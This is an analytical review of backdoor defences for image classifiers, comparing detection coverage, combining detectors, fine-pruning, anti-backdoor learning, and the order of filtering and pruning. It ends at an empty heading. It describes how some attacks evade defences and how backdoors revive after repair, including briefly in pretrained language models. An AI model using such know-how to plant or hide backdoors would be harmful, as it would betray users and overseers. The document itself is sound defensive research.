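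Published comparisons often average a defence's results over attacks. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) also gives the results for each attack, so we can count how many attacks each defence covers. The paper tests whether seven defences can recognise triggered inputs from six attacks, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The table below counts an attack as covered if the defence flagged at least 90% of triggered inputs and at most 10% of clean ones.

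| Defence | CIFAR-10: average detection | CIFAR-10: attacks covered | Traffic signs: average detection | Traffic signs: attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 0 of 6 | 24.7% | 0 of 6 |
| Fine-pruning | 96.5% | 0 of 6 | 78.3% | 2 of 6 |
| SCAn | 79.9% | 4 of 6 | 45.6% | 1 of 6 |
| ShrinkPad | 64.7% | 1 of 6 | 66.0% | 1 of 6 |
| STRIP | 44.4% | 0 of 6 | 28.9% | 0 of 6 |
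| Randomised smoothing | 24.5% | 1 of 6 | 11.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Layer-wise analysis | 98.1% | 6 of 6 | 100.0% | 6 of 6 |

SCAn looks for classes whose representations fit two groups better than one. STRIP mixes the input with clean images and flags the input if the prediction stays the same, since a strong trigger survives the mixing. Jebreel and colleagues made detectors from fine-pruning, ShrinkPad (which shrinks and pads the image) and randomised smoothing (which averages predictions over noisy copies) by flagging any input whose prediction changed when they applied the defence.

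Activation clustering has the best average on CIFAR-10 among the older methods, but it covers none of the attacks because it flagged about 32% of clean inputs. SCAn's average was 79.9%, but it caught between 84% and 100% of the inputs from five attacks and only 0.02% of those from the label-consistent attack. An attacker who learned this would use the label-consistent attack, and the defender could not then use the average to estimate the risk.

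The last row shows the method Jebreel and colleagues propose. It compares an input with clean examples at the layers where they expect poisoned and clean inputs to differ most. Its false alarm rates on the traffic signs ranged from 4.7% to 6.7%, so with a limit of 5% instead of 10%, its coverage there would drop from six attacks to one. They also chose a detection threshold that gave a reasonable balance on both data sets, so the result is less informative about data or attacks not used in that choice.

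On the traffic signs, fine-pruning, SCAn and ShrinkPad all cover ISSBA, an attack that gives each image its own invisible trigger. Fine-pruning also covers the input-aware attack. None of the six older defences covers any of the other four attacks, so the defences that succeed here mostly do so against the same attack.

Like the TrojAI fidelity measure, a score that merges attack success with clean accuracy also hides coverage. The results that Wu and colleagues report across attacks and data sets rest mainly on their defence effectiveness rate:

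DER = (max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% without reducing clean accuracy scores 0.9, and so does one that cuts it from 100% to 0% but loses 20 points of clean accuracy. Neither covers the attack if coverage requires attack success of at most 10% and a loss of at most 5 points of clean accuracy.

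### The arithmetic of a second detector

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and the defender acts if either raises an alarm. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks get through. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 20% still get through, so the second detector adds nothing.

Most cases will lie between these two. Let q be the share of attacks that each detector misses. The correlation r between their misses is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds q², divided by q(1 − q), which is the largest possible excess. Rearranging gives

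joint miss rate = q² + r·q(1 − q)

With q = 0.2 and an assumed correlation of 0.7, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.152, or 15.2%. Out of 100 attacks, the first detector misses 20, and the second catches about 5 of those, compared with 16 if their misses were independent. The gain over one detector is (1 − r)·q(1 − q), so a correlation of 0.7 removes 70% of the gain that independent misses would bring. The correlation can also be negative, and at −0.25 two such detectors never miss the same attack.

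The same formula applies to false alarms. If two independent detectors each flag 5% of clean inputs, and either can raise the alarm, they will flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of clean inputs. If both must flag an input to raise the alarm, the rate falls to 0.05² = 0.25%, but an attack gets through whenever either detector misses it. The table gives all four rates, assuming the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

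| Correlation | Missed attacks, either may raise the alarm | False alarms, either may raise the alarm | Missed attacks, both must agree | False alarms, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 9.75% | 36.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.7 | 15.2% | 6.4% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

A pair of detectors that catches more attacks but raises more false alarms may be no better than one detector with a more sensitive setting. If either detector can raise the alarm, the defender has to make both stricter to bring the pair's false alarm rate back to 5%. If their false alarms are independent, each can flag only about 2.5% of clean inputs. Suppose this raises the share of attacks that each one misses from 20% to 30%. If the misses are independent, the pair misses 9% of attacks, which is still much better than the 20% that one detector misses at its original setting. If the misses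 have a correlation of 0.7, the pair misses 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.21 = 23.7%, which is worse than using that one detector alone.

Defences probably tend to fail on the same attacks, because some attacks are harder for every defence to catch. Abad and colleagues also tried three detectors that judge whole models, including Wang and colleagues' trigger reconstruction. The detectors recognised BadNets and AdvDoor across different network designs, but missed Narcissus wherever that attack had worked.

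Two detectors' errors can be correlated overall even when they are independent within each attack. Suppose half of all triggered inputs carry a patch and half a blended trigger, and each detector catches every patch but misses 40% of the blended triggers. Each then misses 20% overall. Both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the blended triggers, or 8% of all triggered inputs, which is twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent overall. Multiplying two average miss rates therefore tends to overestimate how much the pair will catch.

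Separate results for two detectors also don't show whether the pair covers an attack. In the traffic-sign tests of Jebreel and colleagues, SCAn flagged 54.1% of the inputs triggered by WaNet and fine-pruning flagged 67.1%, with false alarm rates of 1.9% and 3.2%. If an input were flagged whenever either detector flagged it, the pair's false alarm rate would be at most 5.1%. Its detection rate would be 67.1% if fine-pruning caught everything that SCAn did, 84.9% if their misses were independent, and 100% if they never missed the same input. Whether the pair reaches 90% and covers WaNet depends on how many triggered inputs both detectors miss, which can be measured only by running them on the same inputs.

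### A fair test of a combination

A combination should be compared with the best single defence the defender could have chosen before knowing the attack. Both should have the same false alarm rate, or lose the same amount of clean accuracy if they repair the model. They should be tested on attacks that nobody used to select the defences, set their thresholds or choose the rule for merging their verdicts. The single defence should also be tuned as much as the combination, since Wu and colleagues found that most defences, especially those that prune, are sensitive to a few critical settings.

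Pang and colleagues compared STRIP with NEO, each set to a false alarm rate of 5%. NEO covers parts of an image with a small block and looks for a position where this changes the prediction.

| Attack | How it works | Triggered inputs STRIP detected | Triggered inputs NEO detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 7% | 29% |
| TrojanNN | Pattern designed to activate chosen neurons | 13% | 23% |
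| Reflection | Trigger resembles a reflection in glass | 34% | 29% |
| Targeted | Pattern placed at random positions | 27% | 36% |
| Latent | Trains the internal representation, to survive fine-tuning | 91% | 29% |
| Added module | Extra component that overrides the prediction | 10% | 64% |
| Adversarial embedding | Makes triggered and clean representations alike | 7% | 28% |
| Co-optimised (IMC) | Optimises trigger and model together | 99% | 29% |

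STRIP catches nearly everything from two attacks and little from most others, for an average of 36%. NEO has a similar average, 33%, but catches about 30% from nearly every attack.

A defender who could test both detectors on the first four attacks before facing the last four would choose NEO, which has the better average on the first four (29% against 20%). On the last four, NEO detects 37.5% of triggered inputs on average, so a combination has to detect more than that to improve on this choice.

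With hindsight, the defender would have chosen STRIP, which averages about 52% on the last four attacks. Picking the better detector for each attack would reach about 70%, but no real defender can do this because it requires knowing the attack. A pair that detected 45% would still be worth having, so it is a mistake to reject a pair for falling short of these hindsight figures. It is also a mistake to compare a pair only with its weaker member, or with a detector nobody would have chosen, and credit any improvement to combining.

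The 70% also doesn't describe running both detectors unchanged. If either could raise the alarm, the pair would detect at least as much as the better detector on each attack, but its false alarm rate could be as high as 10%. Both detectors would need stricter thresholds to return to 5%, and the published figures don't show how far detection would then fall.

Pang and colleagues conclude that complementary defences make a system much more robust, but their experimental evidence is a single case. They adapted the IMC attack to evade STRIP, then inspected the resulting model with ABS, which searches for neurons that strongly favour one class, and ABS found the backdoor. ABS had also flagged IMC models that were not adapted to any defence, with an anomaly index of 3.15, above the usual cut-off of 2. ABS alone would therefore have caught the attack in both forms, so STRIP added nothing. The experiment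 shows that evading one defence need not help against another. Showing that the pair beats ABS alone would require an attack that ABS misses and STRIP catches.

Evidence from complete combinations is also scarce because at most nine of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed combine a defence at an earlier stage with one for the finished model. Small differences in those papers may be due to chance, because results can change from one run to the next. When Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. If one attack in a set of eight crosses the ceiling by chance, coverage changes by 12.5 percentage points.

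## Defences built in stages, from fine-pruning onward

Fine-pruning was the first well-known combination of backdoor defences. It prunes a network, then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data. Liu and colleagues tested the two steps separately and together, so their 2018 results show how much the combination adds.

### Why pruning and fine-tuning need each other

Fine-tuning alone often fails because training changes a weight only if that weight affects the network's errors on the training data. Neurons that serve only the backdoor have zero output on clean images, so they don't affect those errors, and their weights barely change when the network is trained on such images.

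Pruning removes these neurons, but it fails if the attacker has put the backdoor in active ones. In their pruning-aware attack, Liu and colleagues removed the quiet neurons from a clean network, planted the backdoor in what was left, and then put the quiet neurons back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. On the face recogniser, the attack success rate did not fall until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On the spoken-digit network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

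Fine-pruning handles both attacks. In the ordinary attack, pruning removes the backdoor neurons and fine-tuning restores any accuracy lost in pruning. In the pruning-aware attack, pruning removes only decoy neurons, but the backdoor is in neurons that clean images activate, so fine-tuning can change their weights.

The table gives the attack success rate in each test.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
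|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The spoken-digit test gives the best evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning. Against the ordinary attack, the attack success rate was 13% after pruning alone, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, and 2% after both. On faces, the combination added nothing because fine-tuning alone had already removed the backdoor. On traffic signs, it improved on the better single step by only five or six percentage points. The attack success rate there remained high, though that test counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

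Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy very little. The paper's abstract gives a best case of 0% attack success for a loss of 0.4 percentage points. This appears to be the pruning-aware attack on spoken digits, where the repaired network reached 98.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the network with the ordinary backdoor. The pruning-aware network had 98.8% before its repair, so the repair itself lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, the largest loss in any of the six tests. On traffic signs, clean accuracy rose.

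Liu and colleagues also argued that a well-informed attacker facing only fine-tuning would do better to choose the ordinary attack. That is true for traffic signs, but on spoken digits the pruning-aware attack succeeded more often, 52% of the time compared with 43.5% for the ordinary attack. The defender does not need to know which attack the attacker would choose, because fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning against both attacks on all three networks.

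These results are now dated. The three networks were all of the same broad type, and the attacks were from 2017. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested fine-pruning against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that it lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 75.1%. On German traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, the rate stayed above 93%. Even BadNets still succeeded almost every time. Pang and colleagues' much better results on CIFAR-10 suggest that fine-pruning's performance depends heavily on the network and settings. Later tests also found larger losses of clean accuracy.

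### Isolating suspicious examples, then unlearning them

Fine-pruning does not identify poisoned examples. Another kind of staged defence first finds some of them, then uses them to remove the backdoor. Anti-backdoor learning, the standard case, requires the training data and control of the training run, but no trusted clean sample.

The method relies on how quickly networks learn a trigger. A trigger that always goes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a cat or a lorry. Networks are trained to reduce the loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the given label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss. It fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine cases, and in six the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data.

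Picking the images with the lowest loss is not a reliable way to find poisoned ones, because the network soon learns many clean images well too. In a test with BadNets, Li and colleagues trained normally for 20 passes and took the 1% of images with the lowest loss. Only 26% of these were poisoned.

They therefore changed the early part of training. If ℓ is the loss on an example, the network minimises

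sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ

Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above 0.5. When the loss falls below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples stays near 0.5, but the network learns the poisoned ones so quickly that their loss drops well below that. With this change, the isolated 1% contained only poisoned images.

The rest of the procedure turns these images against the backdoor. The network trains normally for another 60 passes to recover its accuracy. In the last 20 passes, it minimises

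average loss on the remaining data − average loss on the isolated examples

The minus sign means that the network moves away from the label the attacker gave the isolated images.

This unlearning step makes up for the small number of images isolated. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 gives 5,000 poisoned images, of which the first step isolates only 500. When Li and colleagues deleted those 500 and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time, because the other 4,500 were enough to replant the backdoor. Unlearning the same 500 reduced the attack success rate to 3.0%. The isolated images share their trigger and target class with the remaining ones, so unlearning the link in a few images can break it for all of them. Deleting and retraining worked much better when the first step isolated 20% of the data, leaving an attack success rate of 11.2%, but it also discarded at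 least 5,000 clean images.

Across the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning left an average attack success rate of 7.7% and slightly raised average clean accuracy. If an attack counts as covered when its success rate is at most 15% and clean accuracy falls by no more than 5 points, anti-backdoor learning covers seven of the ten, and NAD, the best of the other methods tested, covers four. Anti-backdoor learning does not cover the blended attack (16.2%), the input-aware attack (18.5%) or an attack that uses a mixture of ordinary features as its trigger (29.8%). NAD, a single defence, did better than the anti-backdoor learning chain on the blended attack, with a success rate of 4.6%.

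### When the first step isolates the wrong examples

Unlearning cannot remove a backdoor if the isolated examples do not contain its trigger. In one case in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, none of the 500 isolated examples were poisoned. *Setting the Trap* (2023) reports a similar problem in pretrained language models. Fewer than 20% of the examples that anti-backdoor learning isolated were poisoned, even after a search for better settings, and the attack success rate remained high after unlearning.

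The likely cause is a change in the order of learning. A pretrained model has already learned a lot about language, so the real task can be easier for it than the trigger. In that case, the examples it learns first are mostly clean. The first step still isolates 1% of the data, with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

The mistake probably harms clean accuracy less than security. Li and colleagues also ran their method on CIFAR-10 without any poison, so every isolated image was clean. The model reached 88.4% accuracy, against 89.1% for ordinary training. The owner of a poisoned model would see a similarly small loss and could easily conclude that the defence had worked.

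Trigger reconstruction can also supply the examples for unlearning. Li and colleagues reconstructed triggers from 500 clean images and made backdoored models unlearn them. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3% for four attacks, including a blended one. However, a defender who repairs a model only after a detector raises an alarm will leave in place any backdoor the detector misses.

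*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) tested a repair of this kind, based on Wang and colleagues' trigger reconstruction, against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The repair reduced the success rates of three attacks to less than 3%. The success rates of the other four, including the blended attack and WaNet, were unchanged to two decimal places. The most plausible explanation is that the detector flagged no class, so the repair never ran.

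A chain of this kind can cover an attack only if its first step finds usable evidence of that attack. If it finds none, improving the unlearning step will not help, and replacing the first step may not either. Li and colleagues tried activation clustering and spectral signatures to isolate the 1%, and both worked well for BadNets and a Trojan attack but poorly for four others. Fine-pruning does not depend on its first step in this way, because the defender fine-tunes the network whatever the pruning step has removed.

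### A two-stage filter for incoming images

Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, describe a defence for users who can only send images to a model and see its predictions. It changes the image and leaves the model alone:

1. Shrink the image by a random factor, then enlarge it again with a super-resolution network, which has learned to restore detail in small pictures. This breaks up triggers that depend on exact pixels.
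2. Have the model classify the result. If the label has changed, assume that there was a trigger and keep the new label.
3. If the label has not changed, split the resized image into frequency bands, which range from gradual changes across the picture to fine detail. Remove one band at a time and classify each version.
4. If removing a band changes the label, use that version. If nothing changes it, treat the original image as clean.

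Miah and Bi measured how much each stage contributes, using 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images for each of nine attacks. The table gives the remaining attack success rate, which was at least 99.7% for all nine attacks without a defence.

| Attack | Resizing alone | Frequency filtering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Blended | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% |
| WaNet | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
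| Clean-label | 0% | 95.1% | 0% |
| BppAttack (reduces the number of colour levels) | 2.4% | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| Trojan | 11.3% | 69.1% | 3.6% |
| Poison Ink (an invisible trigger) | 16.5% | 88.0% | 5.8% |
| SIG (a wave pattern across the image) | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| LF (a smooth trigger across the image) | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |

Resizing handles most of the attacks but barely affects SIG and LF. Frequency filtering works on those two but does little against the other seven. If we ignore clean accuracy and set a ceiling of 15%, resizing covers six attacks, filtering covers one and the pair covers eight. This is direct evidence that the stages complement each other, because Miah and Bi tested each stage alone and both together against the same attacks.

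The table also shows the chain doing worse than one of its parts. Filtering alone reduced SIG to 3.2%, but the chain left it at 22.6%. A likely reason is that the filter receives the resized image, in which the super-resolution network may have altered the wave pattern. The main tests, which included a tenth attack, support this explanation. In those tests, the same network left SIG at 35.6%, while a different one reduced it to 1.1%.

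Small differences between the columns should be read with caution. The pair left LF at 11.1% in the table but at 1.6% in the main tests with the same network. Its ten-point advantage over filtering alone on LF is barely larger than this 9.5-point difference between two tests of the same defence.

The defence also makes mistakes on clean images. If resizing degrades a clean image enough to change its predicted label, the defence treats the change as a sign of a trigger and keeps the wrong label. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell by 5.4 to 8.5 points for eight of the ten attacks. At the 15% ceiling, Lite-BD covers nine of the ten attacks if the defender accepts a 10-point loss in clean accuracy, but only one if the limit is 5 points.

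### Backdoors that remain after a repair

Lite-BD leaves the backdoor in the model by design. Repairs are meant to remove it, but the usual test only checks whether the attacker's original trigger still works right after the repair. Two studies from 2024 argue that a model can pass this test with much of its backdoor intact.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored models with five methods, then trained them for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The attack success rate rose again to about 82% on average in models repaired by one of the best pruning methods, and to about 85% in those repaired by one of the best fine-tuning methods. Models that had never had a backdoor did not acquire one from the same training, so the repaired models must have kept something that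 made the backdoor easier to learn.

This matters to an owner who repairs a model and later trains it on new data that may contain some poison. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without changing the weights, by slightly altering triggered images based on how the repaired model responded. These alterations raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points.

One repair did last. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on correctly labelled images that carried the real trigger. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was then 1.3%, and the further training raised it only to 2.2%. Real defenders can't do this because they don't know the trigger, but the result shows that a lasting repair is possible and gives a standard for judging others.

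Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the weights from the backdoored model. They mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original. For the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the original's share was somewhat more than half. For the repair with the real trigger, it stayed at or below 2% until the original's share passed about 80%. The ordinary repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger no longer worked, which left the weights close enough to the original that a little training could restore the backdoor.

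Zhu and colleagues identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images in the backdoored, repaired and clean models. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is 1 if the repaired model behaves like the backdoored one and 0 if it behaves like the clean one. It stayed high after several repairs that had brought the attack success rate close to zero. This suggests that the backdoor remained, but a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so it may resemble that model more than it resembles a separately trained clean one even if the backdoor is gone.

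They also revived backdoors by slightly altering the trigger. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the altered triggers succeeded 79.3% of the time on repaired models, averaged over four combinations of network and data set. But they also succeeded 61.7% of the time on models that had never had a backdoor, so most of this success reflects the general weakness of image classifiers to small, carefully chosen changes. Only the difference of about 18 points might come from a dormant backdoor. It varied from 9 points for one network on CIFAR-10 to 31 points for the same network on Tiny ImageNet.

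Neither study tested fine-pruning or anti-backdoor learning, so the results do not show how lasting those repairs are. The studies do cover newer forms of pruning, fine-tuning and trigger reconstruction, so it is unwise to assume that the older chains are exempt. Reese and colleagues also describe complete removal as an unsolved problem and warn that weaknesses may remain in a repaired model.

A defender could add another stage to deal with the dormant backdoor that the repair leaves behind. Zhu and colleagues tried adding random noise to every incoming image. For one repaired model, raising the noise from a low to a high level cut the success rate of the revived attack from 82% to 58%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 92% to 67%. Noise does not target the backdoor, and here it reduced clean accuracy about as much as it reduced the attack's success rate.

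Min and colleagues had more success with path-aware minimization. This method first reconstructs a trigger, adds it to clean images and labels them correctly. It then fine-tunes the model on these images, but calculates each weight update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model. The backdoor is stronger there, so training continues to act against it after the trigger has stopped working on the fine-tuned model.

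After the same further training that had revived the other backdoors, the average attack success rate was 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Repair with the real trigger left success rates of 2.2% and 0.9%, respectively. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. The method's designers ran these tests themselves, and the tests target the weakness the method was built to correct.

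In the designs that worked, the researchers knew what the earlier step would miss and chose a later step that could handle it. Fine-tuning can change the neurons that pruning has to leave in place, and unlearning can deal with poisoned images that the first step did not isolate. Two existing defences, such as activation clustering and fine-pruning, may not correct each other's failures when combined, because nobody designed them to.

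## Filtering the data and pruning the model: why the order matters

A defender who holds the training data and a trusted clean sample can combine activation clustering, which filters the data, with fine-pruning, which prunes the network, in either order. They can filter the data, retrain the network and then prune it, or they can prune the network, use the pruned network to filter the data, and then retrain. In *Backdoor defenses*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, Milakovic (2021) tested each defence alone and then both in each order on ten backdoored image classifiers, without adapting either defence to the other.

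### Ten backdoored models

Six of the models classify German traffic signs. The attacker wants the network to mistake a 120 km/h speed-limit sign for a stop sign when a small mark appears near its middle. The mark is a 2-by-2-pixel square or a four-pixel pattern, each in yellow or white, or a 4-by-4-pixel yellow square. The small yellow square appears in two models. One has about 50 poisoned images and an attack success rate of 99.3%. The other has 14 and a rate of 51.5%, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants a car to crash. Colour made a large difference, since the white triggers needed 258 poisoned images to get above 95%.

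The other four models recognise faces, with green or black sunglasses as the trigger. Two were trained on about 529,000 frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people, and two on 2,500 photographs of 57 people. For the smaller set, Milakovic retrained only the last layer of a network that others had already trained, using the poisoned data. This may be why the attack never succeeded more than 70% of the time with that set.

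She had planned to test four defences but could use only two in the combinations. Spectral signatures, as implemented in the software library she used, flagged every training example as poisoned. It did the same on the library's own handwritten-digit example. The fault is therefore more likely to be in the software than in the method, which Tran and colleagues designed to remove a limited number of examples from each class.

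The other unsuccessful defence, data provenance, groups training examples by their origin and retrains the model without each group in turn to see whether accuracy improves. Milakovic assigned the images to imaginary cameras and gave all the poisoned ones to the same camera. The defence flagged nothing on the smaller face set or on a subset of the traffic signs, even when she raised the poison in the traffic signs to 60%. It was too slow to finish on the YouTube faces. A backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean images, so comparing accuracy is unlikely to reveal one.

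### What each defence did alone

The library offered two tests for deciding which group of activations was poison, one based on distance and one on size. The distance test flagged all the data, so Milakovic used the size test. Neither is exclusionary reclassification, Chen and colleagues' most reliable test. On the traffic signs, the filter discarded 30% to 33% of the training set however much poison the set contained. This suggests the filter deleted the smaller group in most classes, including clean ones.

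Chen and colleagues had not tested their filter on classes with less than 10% poison. Milakovic did, by training a series of models with the small yellow square and increasing the amount of poison one percentage point at a time. The filter removed no poisoned images at 2% or 4%, began to find some at 5%, and removed more than 80% of them at 8% and 10%. With the larger square, it again found none at 2% or 4%, but found more than 80% at 6%.

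Filtering makes matters worse when it finds no poison. Milakovic calculates that removing about a third of the clean images and none of the poisoned ones raises the poisoned share of the data from 2% to 2.94%. In the model with 14 poisoned images, the attack success rate rose from 51.5% to 60.0% after filtering and retraining.

Finding most of the poison did not help much on the traffic signs either. For the yellow pattern, the filter removed 39 of the 44 poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time, probably because retraining started from the backdoored weights. When Milakovic trained a model with the same pattern at 2% poison, or roughly 14 images, the attack succeeded only 56.1% of the time. The five images the filter missed would be unlikely to produce a stronger backdoor in a network trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues retrain from scratch after deleting poison,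 so activation clustering probably looks weaker here than it would if used as intended.

For fine-pruning, Milakovic followed Liu and colleagues in letting clean accuracy fall by about 4% during pruning. This removed 91 to 105 of the 128 channels in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign networks. The attack success rate fell by 4 to 29 percentage points.

On the YouTube faces, Milakovic reached the accuracy limit after pruning only 10 or 16 of the 60 channels in the layer she chose, and the attacks still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. The pruning may have stopped too early, since Liu and colleagues had to remove more than two thirds of the channels before their attacks weakened sharply.

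### The results in both orders

The table gives the attack success rate that remained after each treatment. The last row is the mean of the ten models.

| Model and trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | Fine-pruning | Clustering, then fine-pruning | Fine-pruning, then clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, small yellow square, about 50 poisoned images | 99.3% | 100% | 86.7% | 63.0% | 97.8% |
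| Signs, small yellow square, 14 poisoned images | 51.5% | 60.0% | 35.2% | 48.1% | 52.3% |
| Signs, yellow pattern | 100% | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 99.3% |
| Signs, white square | 95.2% | 93.7% | 90.7% | 78.9% | 94.1% |
| Signs, white pattern | 98.9% | 100% | 74.4% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Signs, large yellow square | 97.4% | 100% | 68.1% | 100% | 100% |
| YouTube faces, green sunglasses | 100% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 20% |
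| YouTube faces, black sunglasses | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Smaller face set, green sunglasses | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Smaller face set, black sunglasses | 70% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Mean | 87.2% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 66.6% | 73.2% |

Filtering first and then fine-pruning did better than either defence alone on five of the ten models, tied with fine-pruning on one, and did worse than the better single defence on four. Picking the better single defence for each model with hindsight would have given a mean of 61.8%. The realistic alternative, using fine-pruning every time, has a mean of 66.8%, practically the same as the chain's 66.6%.

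This average combines a gain on faces with a loss on traffic signs. On faces, the chain left a mean of 47.5%, compared with 55% for fine-pruning alone. On signs, it left 79.4%, compared with 74.7%.

Fine-pruning before filtering did better than both single defences on only two models, and its mean was worse than that of fine-pruning alone. Pruning, fine-tuning, filtering and retraining left 90.3% on the traffic signs, compared with 90.4% for the undefended models.

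Filtering first left a lower attack success rate than pruning first on seven models, the same rate on two and a higher rate on one. The higher rate was on the YouTube model with green sunglasses, where filtering first left 80% and pruning first left 20%. This difference is large enough to give both orders the same mean rate on the face models.

Milakovic concludes that filtering first is much better than pruning first. Part of her case is that filtering first outperformed activation clustering on nine models, while pruning first did so on only five. But she counted a tie as a win for filtering first and did not count three ties for pruning first. Without ties, the counts are eight and five.

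None of the treatments reduced the attack success rate below 20% on any model, so with a ceiling of 15%, both single defences and both chains had zero coverage. The experiment is useful for studying how two defences affect each other, but it doesn't include a combination that would have protected anyone.

### Why pruning first gives worse results

Milakovic's explanation is that a pruned network learns the trigger again if the defender retrains it on data containing poison that the filter missed. Pruning has already removed the quiet neurons, so the backdoor has to use active ones, which are hard to prune without losing clean accuracy.

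A defender who prunes first and then filters badly therefore comes close to accidentally repeating the pruning-aware attack of Liu and colleagues. They countered that attack by fine-tuning on clean data, so another round of fine-tuning after filtering might help here too, although Milakovic did not try it.

Her counts of poisoned images show how often the filter failed after pruning.

| Model and trigger | Poisoned images removed by clustering alone | Poisoned images removed by clustering after fine-pruning |
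|---|---|---|
| Signs, small yellow square, about 50 poisoned images | 35 of 52 | 0 of 44 |
| Signs, small yellow square, 14 poisoned images | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Signs, yellow pattern | 39 of 44 | 38 of 44 |
| Signs, white square | 194 of 258 | 0 of 258 |
| Signs, white pattern | 197 of 258 | 163 of 258 |
| Signs, large yellow square | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| YouTube faces, green sunglasses | 12 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
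| YouTube faces, black sunglasses | 1 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Smaller face set, green sunglasses | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Smaller face set, black sunglasses | 25 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

(Milakovic gives two different totals for the first model and does not explain why.)

When the filter ran after fine-pruning, it removed no poison on four of the six traffic-sign models, while discarding between 31% and 33% of the training set. Retraining then brought the backdoor back, and the attack success rate rose on all six models. For the large yellow square, fine-pruning had reduced the rate to 68.1%, and retraining returned it to 100%.

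In two of those four models, the filter had also failed without pruning because there was too little poison. In the other two, pruning seems to have caused the failure. For the white square, the filter found 194 poisoned images using the original network and none using the pruned one. Pruning removes neurons whose activity the filter uses to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones. Fine-pruning weakened the backdoor enough that the filter missed the poison, but the attack still worked.

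That gives a defender a general reason to look for poisoned data before repairing the model, at least when the filter relies on traces of the backdoor. A defender who retrains from scratch after filtering has another reason, because retraining replaces all the weights that any earlier fine-pruning adjusted and keeps only the network's smaller size.

Milakovic did not map the activations again after the last step, so her results don't show that the backdoor moved into active neurons. They also fit a simpler explanation. On the traffic signs, pruning and then filtering gave attack success rates less than 8 points from those of filtering alone, so retraining on poisoned data apparently restored the backdoor to about the same strength with or without the quiet neurons. The most important factor was that the last step trained the network on data containing poison. When fine-pruning comes last,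 the final training uses clean images.

Filtering first helps only if the filter finds poison. In the two models where it found none, filtering and then fine-pruning did worse than fine-pruning alone. In the other eight, the combination did better than fine-pruning alone five times, the same once and worse twice. The defender can't tell from the amount of data removed whether the filter found poison, because it discards about a third of the traffic signs either way.

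One result fits none of these explanations. For the green sunglasses trigger on YouTube faces, activation clustering reduced the attack success rate to 30%, and fine-pruning then raised it to 80%. Milakovic suggests that fine-pruning removed too few channels, 8 out of 60. That could explain why the rate did not fall further, but not why it rose, since fine-tuning on clean images does not train a network to respond to a trigger.

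### How reliable the experiment is

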